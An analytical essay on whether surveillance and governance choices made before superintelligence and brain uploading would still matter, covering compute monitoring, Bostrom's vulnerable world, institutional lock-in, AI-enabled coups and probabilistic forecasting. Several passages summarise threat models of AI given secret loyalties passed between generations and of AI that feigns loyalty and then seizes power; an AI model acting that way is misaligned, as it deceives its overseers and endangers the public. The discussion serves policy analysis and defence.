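Digital minds don't need Friedman's wheat field, but they do need chips, electricity, cooling and buildings. These are all physical, so cameras would still have to watch them. At 1 kilowatt per unit, an upload that needs 20,000 H100-equivalents draws 20 megawatts, about as much as a small town.

Guards would therefore want to watch power stations, data centres and chip factories, and governments would want to know what their rivals were building. Friedman warns that governments can't tax income that people earn and spend entirely online, but most digital minds would have to spend a large part of their income on hardware and electricity, which tax collectors could observe.

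Surveillance would have different targets. Today, police watch people to find out whether somebody is building a weapon. If robots did the building, the person or AI in charge might never go near the workshop, so investigators would learn more from the robots' records and from deliveries of materials than from a camera outside a suspect's house.

Researchers have already proposed ways to monitor large computing sites, mainly to enforce future limits on AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper led by Girish Sastry and Lennart Heim, explains why hardware is convenient to regulate. Large data centres are hard to hide, governments can count chips and deny them to a buyer, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Algorithms lack these properties because anyone can copy them.

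Yonadav Shavit proposed a more detailed scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a short fingerprint of the model it was training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and developers would have to show that the fingerprints came from permitted training runs. A register of chips would help inspectors notice missing ones.

A simple calculation shows when sampling works. If a forbidden activity occupies a share q of all chips, and inspectors check n chips at random, the chance that they find it is

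P = 1 − (1 − q)^n,

assuming that they can reach every chip and that a check always reveals what the chip was doing. Suppose a thief runs a stolen copy of the nurse on 20,000 of the world's 100 million chips. About 15,000 checks would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding her. If better software let her run on 20 chips, they would need 15 million checks. Monitoring hardware could therefore protect emulated people well while emulation is expensive and poorly once it becomes cheap.

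An inspector who examines a chip running a mind closely enough to be sure what it is doing may be reading somebody's thoughts, a problem that inspecting a training run does not raise. Fingerprints would partly solve this, because an inspector could use them to check that a host was running only registered people without seeing their thoughts. But fingerprints would not show how the host treated those people.

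### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation with Sandberg, gives a reason to watch people as well as sites. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, which are useful, or grey, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to make, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had found an easy way to build the weapons from things anyone could buy.

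His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns, no global authority can reliably make countries cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would use almost any weapon.

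If one person in a million tried to use an easily made weapon of this kind, there would be 8,000 attempts in a population of 8 billion. If police had a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping all 8,000 would be about 0.03 percent. Even at 99.99 percent, it would be only about 45 percent. Ordinary policing mostly finds people after they have committed a crime, which would be too late to prevent these attacks.

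Bostrom therefore describes an extreme alternative in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. He doesn't recommend building this now, and he acknowledges that a government could abuse it or use it to make a tyranny permanent. But he argues that a world with a black ball of this kind might have no better option.

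One reply is that nobody knows whether such a weapon is possible. If the most dangerous weapons still require rare materials or large equipment, inspectors can monitor those and leave most people alone, as they do with enriched uranium. Universal surveillance makes sense only for a weapon that people could build from ordinary goods. Bostrom could answer that a state should prepare the system in advance because it would have no time to build one after discovering such a weapon. But once the system was ready, it could also be misused.

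Friedman made a different objection years earlier, when discussing bans on dangerous technologies. If only government laboratories may work on a technology, they are likely to concentrate on weapons, and the private laboratories that might have found a defence have to stop. Surveillance strong enough to enforce the ban would make this problem worse.

*Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* expects fear of terrorism and war to bring in mass surveillance despite critics' objections. It recommends punishing officials who misuse the system and changing laws that nobody obeys. If most drivers exceed a speed limit by 20 miles an hour, a system that tracks every car would turn most drivers into offenders. Some readers replied that they didn't trust their governments to punish those officials or change those laws.

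Digital minds weaken the case for Bostrom's device, which is worn around the neck, because an AI or upload planning an attack could not wear it. Such a mind would still need a laboratory, robots or a human helper to make a physical weapon, so watching laboratories and robots would become more useful than watching the general public.

Some attacks, though, would need no physical weapon. Software that wiped the data centres where a million people lived would kill them without doing anything a camera could see. Defenders would have to rely on secure computers, backups in other places, and perhaps monitoring what computers do.

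### Minds on private computers

In the 2025 LessWrong discussion, the commenter who wanted the police to oversee private computers was worried about cruelty, not terrorism. They knew of no other way to prevent cruelty, but saw no need to make the recordings public.

Abuse of a digital mind could be harder to detect than abuse of a child. Neighbours, teachers and doctors may notice when parents abuse a child, but a mind on a private computer may never meet anyone except its owner. It has no bruises, and the owner can restore it to an earlier state, so even the victim may remember nothing. Cameras in the owner's house wouldn't help much, because a computer on which a mind is being tortured looks the same as one running accounting software. Encryption would make the abuse even harder to detect if the abuser held the key.

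But officials who could look inside every computer would have as much access to every mind as a bad host has to the minds it runs. A corrupt officer could steal copies, and a hostile government could interrogate them. The commenter's proposal would replace many small owners, each with power over a few minds, with one institution that has power over all of them, which is the arrangement Chomanski wants to avoid.

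That exchange probably wouldn't be necessary for uploads at first. A person who needs 20,000 chips can't live on a home computer. Governments could license the few sites large enough to run uploads, require each host to let its residents speak privately with outsiders, and leave household machines alone. A host might present a contented copy in place of a suffering one, so inspectors would also have to check how many copies it was running. Staged visits are also a problem in prisons and care homes, where inspection still prevents some abuse.

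If a mind could run on a few chips, owners could hide it among billions of ordinary devices, and licensing large sites would miss it. Small AI models already run on laptops, and nobody knows how to establish whether any AI can suffer. If some of these models can, governments may face the commenter's choice long before anybody has been uploaded. Restricting access to the files for such minds would reduce the problem, but files are easy to copy, so the commenter may well be right that only some inspection of private computers would protect the minds.

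### Which kinds of surveillance lose importance and which gain

What surveillance would still do depends largely on whether people upload or only hand over work to AI. Within 20 years of human-level AI, there is about a 55 percent chance that AI makes most important decisions, but only about a 2 percent chance that most people have uploaded. The middle column of the table is therefore a much better guide to that period.

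| Target of physical surveillance | If AI decides and people keep their bodies | If most people have uploaded |
|---|---|---|
| People in streets and homes | Less influence on the future, but just as important to the people on camera | Important only to those who remain |
| Staff and officials with access to AI systems or digital minds | More important | Much more important |
| Chip factories, data centres and power stations | More important | Much more important |
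| Laboratories, weapons and robots | More important | More important |

Surveillance of ordinary private life would lose the most relevance. A government that no longer depends on its citizens' work has less reason to monitor their private conversations. It would still watch for anyone who might sabotage a power station or persuade an engineer to shut down a data centre, so political surveillance would probably narrow before it disappeared. A woman hiding from a violent former husband would face the same risk of being tracked as she does now.

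Surveillance would be most useful for watching the people who can reach the hardware, because one technician with the right access could copy or delete more people than any murderer has killed. So few people would have this access that they could be watched closely without filming everyone else. As in Brin's cities, the difficult part is deciding who can see the footage. If only the data centre's owner can see it, the cameras would protect the owner from the staff but leave the residents unprotected from the owner.

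## Checking which institutions would outlast the transition

Somebody will have to decide who watches the data centres and who may see the footage. Link 4 of the claim implies that today's governments and laws will have no influence on that decision, because superintelligence will eliminate them. This is a reasonable starting point, since most governments and laws in history have disappeared, usually after changes far smaller than the arrival of superintelligence.

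The opposing view is that advanced AI could remove the reasons institutions disappear. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, sets out the case in detail. It defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. This is a slightly higher standard than human-level AI because it includes physical work, but well short of superintelligence.

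### How an institution could last for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say a feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a given moment if an observer would be very uncertain about its outcome before that moment and much less uncertain afterwards. Human extinction would qualify, and so would a constitution that AI enforced for a million years, even if the society living under it kept changing.

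They first argue that written records preserve only a little of what the writers thought, so nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by a new technology. A computer could store a whole mind that understood a set of values and could apply them to unforeseen cases.

Computers make mistakes too, but extra copies make the mistakes almost harmless. Suppose each copy of a file has an independent chance p of 1 in 1,000 of getting a particular bit wrong. If the computer keeps three copies and goes with the majority, the result is wrong only when at least two copies are:

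3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 in a million.

With five copies, the chance is about 1 in 100 million. A fire could destroy every copy in a building, so the institution would also keep copies on several continents and replace any it lost.

Next, the institution needs someone to act on its stored values. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials with aims of their own, but loyal AI could do every job, including policing. It would also remove the problem of an heir who might disagree with the founder, because AI doesn't age and an exact copy can replace a machine that fails.

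Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably loyal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a lasting institution would need to solve only an easier version of this problem, because human-level AI would be capable enough. A dominant institution could also forbid competing AI, which would let it use slow and expensive methods to check its own. And the AI's values would only have to be close to the founders' values, since the founders' human heirs might depart further from those values.

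An AI that keeps learning might gradually change its values, as people do. To prevent this, the institution could store the original version and start a fresh copy for each hard question. It could also start several copies, give them the evidence in different orders and compare their answers. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, likens consulting such copies to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. If the fresh copies disagreed, a cautious institution could avoid the subject, and the most cautious would stop progress in philosophy and technology.

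Finally, the institution has to stop anyone else from overthrowing it. At the extreme, one loyal AI would watch each person all the time. In 2022, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's figures, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching 8 billion people would have cost

8 × 10⁹ × $10 × 8,760 hours ≈ $700 trillion a year,

which is several times the world's economic output. A hundredfold fall in price would bring the cost down to $7 trillion, and a much richer world could pay that easily.

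They think far less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength or leaving to settle parts of space the institution didn't control. It could leave most private conversations unmonitored. This would still be surveillance of the physical world, and it would have to continue for as long as the institution did.

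All of this requires loyal AI, uncontested military and economic power, and a goal that includes keeping that power. An institution could gain the power by conquest, or most of the world's powers could agree to create such an institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are fairly confident that an institution that met these conditions could last for millions of years on Earth, especially if it tolerated stagnation. They are less sure about trillions of years, partly because it might meet aliens. They don't estimate how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

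Emulated people could help, but the institution wouldn't need them. An emulation of a founder could answer new questions much as the founder would have. But each copy would want its own happiness, so copies could come into conflict. They could also change their minds, as people do, in ways the institution may not want. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore expect purpose-built AI to work better, and they expect it to arrive first. If they are right, lock-in could begin before the first upload and even before superintelligence.

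### Why past dictatorships ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks why the most oppressive governments of the twentieth century didn't last longer. He calls them totalitarian because they tried to remake human nature and controlled nearly every part of life to do it.

Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany after less than 13 years, but Hitler had faced no serious opposition at home. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their governments were very secure even while millions of people starved. Totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China weakened when power passed to people who were less willing to accept the harm it caused. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy. In the 1980s Gorbachev began cautious reforms but lost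 control of them, and the Soviet Union collapsed.

Caplan thinks these successors lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A government can cut its officials off from foreigners, but then it falls behind other countries in wealth and weapons. A totalitarian world government would avoid this dilemma because there would be no other countries for its officials to envy or fear.

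Caplan thinks better surveillance would make dissidents easier to find but is "unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer". After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The main danger to the regime came from sceptics inside the party who hid their doubts until they were in charge, and cameras can't record what people privately think.

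Samuel expected the opposite, that total surveillance would make dictatorships last much longer. Caplan's objection works well against cameras in the street, but less well against the surveillance Samuel had in mind, which would record everything an official says, hears and reads for thirty years. A reformer usually needs allies before taking office and has to talk to them. AI could search decades of recordings for a hint of disloyalty, although a reformer who confided in nobody would still escape detection.

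Other technologies might catch even that person. Caplan mentions brain scans that detect hidden scepticism and genetic tests that keep independent-minded people out of the party. An uploaded official would be even easier to check, because whoever ran the computer could question a copy.

Rulers might also avoid the problem by never dying. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded himself in the 1950s and given every post in the Politburo, the police and the army to a copy of himself. But if copies of one person can have conflicting aims, they might be dangerous to one another. Each copy might want to be in charge, and the real Stalin murdered many people he considered rivals.

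Longer lives may make less difference than Caplan expects. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer if nobody aged. That average presumably includes many dictators whom rivals would soon have removed anyway, so a ruler as secure as Stalin could gain much more.

Caplan gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. His estimate falls to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease, and rises to 25 percent if only one country is left. Technology changes his estimate much less. With cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality, it is 3 percent if parents control the screening and 10 percent if governments regulate it extensively.

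MacAskill points out that a lasting dictatorship might eventually need no surveillance. If most of the population were AIs that the ruler had designed to be loyal, nobody would rebel and the ruler would have little reason to watch anyone. Surveillance would matter most in the years before that, while the ruler still depended on people who might turn against the government.

A government could get through those years in stages. If it is secure for 10 years, it can use them to make itself secure for the next 20, and then use those to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Some arithmetic shows why it could work. A government with a 10 percent chance of losing power each decade has a 35 percent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. If it also starts at 10 percent but halves the risk every decade, the chance that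 it never loses power is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 81 percent.

More than half of the total risk comes in the first decade. Surveillance that let a government survive that decade could therefore have permanent effects, even if the government switched the cameras off afterwards.

### Being in power when superintelligence arrives

Surveillance could also have lasting effects by influencing who controls the most capable AI when superintelligence arrives, even if it doesn't keep anyone in power for long. Whoever controls that AI may be able to decide what follows.

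Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why that person or group might face little resistance. Soldiers, officials and workers can refuse a ruler's orders, but AI that replaced them could remove that check on power in any of three ways:

- A head of state could insist on AI soldiers and officials that put the leader's orders above the law.
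- The head of an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty and have each generation of AI build the same loyalty into the next, until some of them were running the army.
- A few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan, design weapons and break into other people's systems.

After a coup, the new ruler could use AI to replace even close allies. If the country led the world in AI, the ruler might also dominate other countries.

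Until the army was automated, the people most able to stop such a plan would be officers who disobeyed orders, engineers who talked to journalists and crowds of protesters. A government that already recorded everyone could identify them early. It might have built the system for a legitimate purpose, such as containing weapons that many people could make, which MacAskill and Bostrom both think widespread surveillance could help governments do. But the same cameras would let a president see who was meeting the opposition.

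Surveillance can also expose plots, but mainly those that involve many people. Suppose each conspirator has an independent 5 percent chance of giving the plan away. A plot that needs 100 people then has a 0.6 percent chance of staying secret, compared with 86 percent for a plot that needs three. If AI does most of the work, three people might be enough, or even one, and microphones in every barracks would pick up nothing.

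Records of what people ask AI to do would be more useful against such a plot. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to tell trusted outsiders who is using their systems, for what purpose and with how much computing power. They also want companies to set up AI to alert independent people if anyone asks it to help with a coup.

How much this matters depends on how long the lag is. If an arrangement has a chance h of ending each year, the chance that it is still in place after n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. The rates in the table are invented, but the columns would differ greatly at most realistic rates.

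| Arrangement in place when AI reaches human level | Chance of ending each year | Still in place after 2 years | Still in place after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional rule | 1% | 98% | 74% |
| Ordinary law | 3% | 94% | 40% |
| Governing party | 10% | 81% | 4% |

If superintelligence comes soon after human-level AI, voters and courts will have very little time to remove a government that used surveillance to get ahead. There is about a one-in-four chance that the lag between the two is two years or less. Supporters of the claim argue that a short lag leaves surveillance policy little time to matter, which is right about its effect on daily life before the change. But the faster people expect the change to be, the more reason they have to care who is in power when it begins.

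### Replies to the case for lock-in

Even if some institution could last for millions of years, that doesn't mean any particular one will. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the path to a stable totalitarian regime as "multiple unlikely steps", since the regime would have to dominate much of the world and then make that dominance last.

**Competition.** Japan almost completely gave up guns while it was isolated, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Other countries could upset a locked-in government in the same way. Caplan doubts that the first country to make a breakthrough in AI could keep it to itself long enough to reorganise world politics. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 post about an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, expects similar abilities to spread to other companies' models and eventually to models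 anyone can download. This would make a monopoly harder to keep, but the post adds that it would reduce the number of people needed to disrupt important systems.

MacAskill replies that competition might end. If AI accelerates progress, a lead of a few months could become overwhelming. In *How to make the future better*, he considers a country that uses a temporary lead to take unclaimed resources elsewhere in the solar system. It could gain up to a billion times the solar energy that reaches Earth and outgrow its rivals without fighting them. Competition could also end without a winner. If defence became much easier than attack, every country might keep what it had, including whatever government it had at the time.

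**AI that nobody controls.** A would-be dictator might rely on AI that only pretends to be loyal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think a coup of this kind could succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself. Link 4 would then be true, because the AI would have abolished human laws along with human government. But an earlier rule against replacing the leader's human colleagues with AI might have prevented this, because those colleagues might have noticed that something was wrong with it.

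**Value drift.** Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that they can't identify and rule out every way an AI's values might change. They also accept that enough careful thought about ethics might lead all institutions to similar conclusions, whatever their initial views, which would make early choices matter much less. MacAskill thinks a human dictator could also have a change of heart, but is less likely than most people to reflect seriously because nobody can make a dictator listen to an opposing argument.

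Many people think the effects of almost any choice fade over long enough periods. MacAskill responds with the idea of persistent path-dependence. An early choice has this property if events could easily have gone another way, its effects last for a large part of civilisation's lifetime, and those effects predictably change how good we should expect the future to be. Few laws come close to meeting all three conditions. Some would have passed anyway, and others have lasting effects that nobody could have predicted.

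MacAskill grants that history has been in constant flux, but compares it to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably and still ends up in one slot. The comparison shows that a changing system can settle down, but not that ours will do so this century. He expects the uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, to fall by only about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

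Other writers are less convinced. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), on the blog Crooked Timber, criticises MacAskill's earlier claim that societies are easy to shape at first and rigid later. Karnofsky's essays on digital people also discuss societies that stay stable for billions of years, but he names lock-in as one of the weakest points in his own case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

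Allowing for these replies, there is perhaps a one-in-three chance that whoever controls the most capable AI during the transition shapes institutions for centuries afterwards. Surveillance policy from before the transition has perhaps a one-in-eight chance of changing who that is. Both figures are judgements, and together they give about a 4 percent chance that such a policy has effects lasting centuries. For rules about who may command AI, the second figure might be one in four, which gives about 8 percent. Nearly all of this chance comes from policies in the one or two countries that lead in AI, and a camera law in a country without advanced AI would almost certainly have no effect that lasts so long.

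Link 4 is therefore probably true of most surveillance rules, but the exceptions could matter enormously.

### A camera law and a command rule

A country with the world's best AI might pass two laws in the year its AI reaches human level. One would require the police to delete street camera footage after 30 days unless a court orders it kept. The other would cover the national AI system, which would run the government's networks and many of the army's robots. Three officials who answer to different institutions would have to approve any major order to the system, and a court could veto it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest rules much like the second law for large groups of autonomous weapons.

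**The camera law, with a 2-year lag.** Under this law, street footage of a demonstration in March no longer exists by May. If the president decides that summer to arrest the organisers, the police can't search the footage, whatever their orders. The law might therefore help an opposition movement survive a dangerous year. Once superintelligence arrives, it could probably identify the demonstrators from phone records, purchases and other people's photographs. The law would then protect very little, unless somebody had written a broader version into the instructions of the AI that enforces the constitution.

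**The command rule, with a 2-year lag.** After eighteen months, the president is losing in the polls and orders the system to postpone the election and cut off the opposition's communications. The system can't act without the other two approvals, and the official who answers to the legislature refuses, so the election goes ahead. Six months later, superintelligence arrives under an elected government, and major orders still need three signatures. Without the rule, the president would have had sole command of the system when superintelligence arrived and might never have faced another election.

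The rule works only if it is built into the AI and outsiders can check that nobody has changed it. If the president's staff could retrain the system overnight, they could make it act without the three signatures.

**The camera law, with a 30-year lag.** The law now affects far more of people's lives. Unless a later government repeals it, people can go to demonstrations, clinics and lovers' flats for three decades without leaving a permanent record on police cameras. It affects the transition less directly. By making opposition less risky, it may help keep elections competitive, so that voters can still remove the government in power thirty years later. But so many other things affect elections over thirty years that nobody could tell how much the law contributed.

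With a 30-year lag, the command rule would go through about seven elections before superintelligence arrives. Legislators can strengthen it after each scandal, officials can learn which orders avoid it, and a war may give somebody an excuse to suspend it. Later politicians will probably have shaped the final version more than the people who wrote the first one. But AI may be able to run an army long before it becomes superintelligent. A president who took sole command in the fifth year would have 25 years to remove every rival, so the original rule might matter most at the beginning.

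## Combining the estimates into a forecast and a choice of priorities

A legislature with time to pass only one of those two laws would want to know how likely the whole claim about surveillance is. All four links have to hold, so the probability of the claim is a product of four numbers, each of which assumes that the earlier links hold:

P(claim) = P(1) × P(2 if 1 holds) × P(3 if 1 and 2 hold) × P(4 if 1, 2 and 3 hold).

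Take a forecaster who gives superintelligence an 80 percent chance of arriving within 15 years of human-level AI. If it does, they give uploading a 60 percent chance of arriving in the same period. If both arrive, they see a 50 percent chance that people then move their lives and work into computers, and if that happens, a 40 percent chance that earlier surveillance rules leave no trace. These numbers only illustrate the method. They give

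0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.096.

So the claim has less than a 10 percent chance of being true, even though the forecaster gave each of the first three links at least a 50 percent chance.

The forecaster could also drop uploading and ask whether AI alone takes over most consequential activity. If that has a 60 percent chance once superintelligence exists, the result is twice as high:

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.192.

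### Why uploading adds little

Requiring uploading lowers the probability because it is another thing that must happen. Uploading could instead count as a second route to the same conclusion, but it would add to the probability only in scenarios where many people upload and AI has not already taken over.

Adding 0.096 to 0.192 to get 0.288 double-counts the worlds in which both things happen. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* discusses this kind of mistake, which can make an event look too likely. If AI had also taken over in nine out of ten worlds with mass uploading, uploading would add only 0.01, for a total of about 0.20.

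Nine out of ten may be too low. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* expects emulations to make a difference during the transition only if a global moratorium holds AI back. It gives about a 1 percent chance that the world agrees to a moratorium and emulations are also useful during it.

The earlier estimates for the 20 years after human-level AI show a much wider gap. They give a 55 percent chance that AI makes most important decisions and a 2 percent chance that most people have uploaded. Both already allow for the wait for the technology, so multiplying them by the chance of superintelligence would count that wait twice. A surveillance policy in a leading AI country has about a 96 percent chance of leaving no effect that lasts for centuries. The claim therefore comes to

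- 0.55 × 0.96 = 0.53 if AI takes over the decisions, and
- 0.02 × 0.96 = 0.02 if people have to move into computers.

Most of the difference between 19 and 53 percent comes from link 4, where the illustrative forecaster said 40 percent instead of 96. Both figures are defensible, because 96 percent is the chance that one policy has no effects lasting centuries, while 40 percent is the chance that none of the world's surveillance rules leaves any trace at all. If 20 policies each had an independent 96 percent chance of leaving no trace, the chance that none of them left one would be only 44 percent.

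Link 4 is also the input that matters most. Because the estimates are multiplied together, raising any of them by a tenth raises the result by a tenth, so the most important is the one reasonable people can disagree about most. In the illustrative case without uploading, raising the probability of superintelligence from 60 to 90 percent raises the answer from 14 to 22 percent. Raising link 4 from 20 to 96 percent raises it from 10 to 46 percent. Much of that range comes from differences in what people mean by a trace, which they can settle before forecasting.

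In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor each multiplied four conditional probabilities to estimate the chance of a nearly ideal future, assuming that AI doesn't seize power. For a world in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, Taylor got 21 percent and MacAskill got 4.4 percent. They almost agreed about the risk of war and pandemics. Most of the gap came from their estimates of the chance that people with good enough values end up in charge, which Taylor put at 57 percent and MacAskill at 16 percent, partly because MacAskill gave some weight to a narrow definition of "good enough".

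### Common errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky warns in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into stages. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50 percent chance, which put his overall chance at about 2 percent. After Trump got through the first four, Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent. A candidate who had survived four stages was evidently stronger than Silver had assumed, so the last two were also more likely.

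**Treating linked events as independent.** Superintelligence and uploading are linked in the same way. The earlier estimates put the chance of a first upload within 20 years of human-level AI at 61 percent, or 71 percent if superintelligence also arrives in that time. The chance of both is therefore about 55 percent (78 percent for superintelligence times 71 percent), but a forecaster who treats them as independent would multiply by 61 percent and get 48 percent. A forecaster has probably made this error if their estimate for uploading stays the same when they assume that superintelligence arrives early.

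Yudkowsky adds that people avoid extreme probabilities, so multiplying through a long list of stages always produces a small number. Someone who split the claim about surveillance into ten steps and gave each 85 percent would end up at 20 percent. Yudkowsky had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he wanted more examples before calling the method a fallacy. Multiplication is sound if the inputs are right. A useful check is to estimate the whole claim directly as well and look for the cause of any large difference.

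Some forecasts give one year for "uploading" and describe a society of uploads from that year on. This treats a first demonstration as general use, when the first upload may be one person on 20,000 chips. Readers can check for this error by asking how many uploads the forecast implies for that year and who is paying for their hardware.

**Counting from a shifting milestone.** In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares human-level AI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can plan for walking through the cloud, and they will later agree that they are above it, but nobody can say at which step they entered it. Ord thinks AI has already reached the haze at the cloud's edge. Two people can therefore look at the same systems and disagree about whether the lag between human-level AI and the first upload has begun. It is a mistake to decide that today's AI already counts as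 human-level and then move the forecast date of the first upload closer instead of lengthening the lag.

Many forecasts leave out deliberate delay. They include only chips, algorithms and experiments, so no law, treaty or company decision could change them. It is also a mistake to assume that a ban would last for ever. The memo on brain emulation gives a moratorium the same chance of collapsing every month. On that assumption, a moratorium that lasts a year on average has a 37 percent chance of holding for the year that emulation might take, and one that lasts ten years on average has a 14 percent chance of holding for twenty.

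### Three worlds to plan for

A single date is a poor basis for a plan. Ord points out that 2028 is the most likely year in Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, yet Kokotajlo thinks there is only a 27 percent chance of it by then and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than about 25 years. Ord recommends preparing for the whole range of dates instead of choosing the most likely year.

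The same advice applies to lags. If "soon" means within 10 years of human-level AI, the earlier estimates make three scenarios about equally likely and leave a 2 percent chance that uploading comes soon and superintelligence late.

| Policy | Both soon (32%) | Superintelligence soon, uploading late (32%) | Both late (34%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on cameras and personal data | Protect people for a few years and may affect who is in power when the change comes | Still matter to billions of people with bodies, though AI may soon be enforcing them | Protect people for decades |
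| Control of computing hardware | Urgent, because the same chips run AI and uploads | Urgent, mainly to control AI | Useful, but needs revising as suppliers change |
| Legal status of digital minds | Needed before the first scan, including rules on consent, copying and deletion | Needed for AI first, while rules for uploads can wait | Time for research and trial cases |
| Limits on concentrated power | Most urgent, with little chance to correct mistakes | Most urgent | Still needed once AI can run an army, but legislators can test and repair them |

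Limits on concentrated power look valuable in every column. Taylor's estimates support this, although they compare different dates for automated AI research, not different lags. If the United States gains a decisive lead, Taylor puts the risk of a coup there at about 22 percent with automation by the end of 2027, 10 percent by 2035 and 7 percent by 2045. The risk falls because later automation probably means slower progress afterwards. But China is more likely to lead at the later dates, and Taylor thinks extreme concentration of power is more likely there. The overall risk is therefore nearly flat, at 24, 20 and 25 percent for the three dates. MacAskill and Taylor say they could easily have ranked them differently on another day, so the small differences mean little.

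Controls on hardware depend much more on timing. Denying a rival advanced chips may hold it back for five years but also give it a reason to build its own chip industry. Ord suggests that American export controls may have backfired in this way by 2035, when China will have had 13 years to catch up. If both technologies arrive late, inspections agreed between rival countries would probably last longer than a policy that relies on one country's lead.

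Rules for uploads are the easiest to postpone, because they are urgent in only one of the three worlds, and even there the first upload would most likely come after superintelligence. But a few basic rules would take little work to write early. A hospital that scans a dying patient needs to know whether the resulting person can refuse to be copied, and who pays for the chips when the patient's money runs out.

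MacAskill and Taylor recommend choosing what to work on by multiplying the probability of each world by the difference the work would make there. Someone who could do three times as much good in a world half as likely should prepare for that world. A lawyer who has spent twenty years on police databases may do far more good by improving a camera law than by starting over on chip inspections, even if the inspections matter more on average.

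### Do present-day projects expire?

Some people argue that most projects with slow benefits are no longer worth starting. If AI is about to transform government, a campaign that takes ten years to change a law will probably finish too late. Any law it wins may soon lose its force, and advanced AI could have done the research and drafting better. On this view, people should count only the benefits that arrive before the transformation, and discount each year's benefits by the chance that it has already happened by then.

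This is a sensible way to count, but the value that remains is often large. Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance each year of making camera laws obsolete. A law already in force would stay useful for another ten years on average. A law that takes three years to pass has a 73 percent chance of taking effect before it is obsolete, so its expected useful life is 7.3 years. In a country of 50 million people, that is 365 million person-years of protection.

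Ord makes a similar calculation about writing a book, which takes about five years to have much influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps 80 percent of its value. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time.

*Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* compares fast and slow projects in one example where AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2040. The fast projects do all their good in the first year, while the slow ones do a fifth as much that year but four times as much in total. If the slow projects' benefits came at a steady rate, their total would overtake that of the fast projects in the sixth year. A donor who expected AGI within three years should therefore choose the fast projects, while one who expected it in 2040 would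 have a good case for the slow ones.

Unfinished work can keep some of its value too. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people can start long research projects now and let AI finish them. A commenter on the post adds that the human leadership or the AI agents would have to choose to continue them. Leaving work for AI to finish suits a study of how to inspect a data centre without reading the minds inside it better than it suits a law, because an unfinished law protects nobody.

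Other work has to be done before advanced AI arrives. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that superintelligence could solve many problems for us, but that some solutions are possible only if people prepare them beforehand. One example is an agreement to share power. Several countries may accept a treaty before anyone knows who will win, because each of them might lose, but a country that has already won has much less reason to sign.

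The harm surveillance does before AI makes it irrelevant matters in its own right. If police use face recognition to find a protester who then spends 2028 to 2036 in prison, no advance in AI in 2037 can give those years back. The fact that AI might make surveillance irrelevant in ten years is therefore not a reason to stop protecting people from it now.

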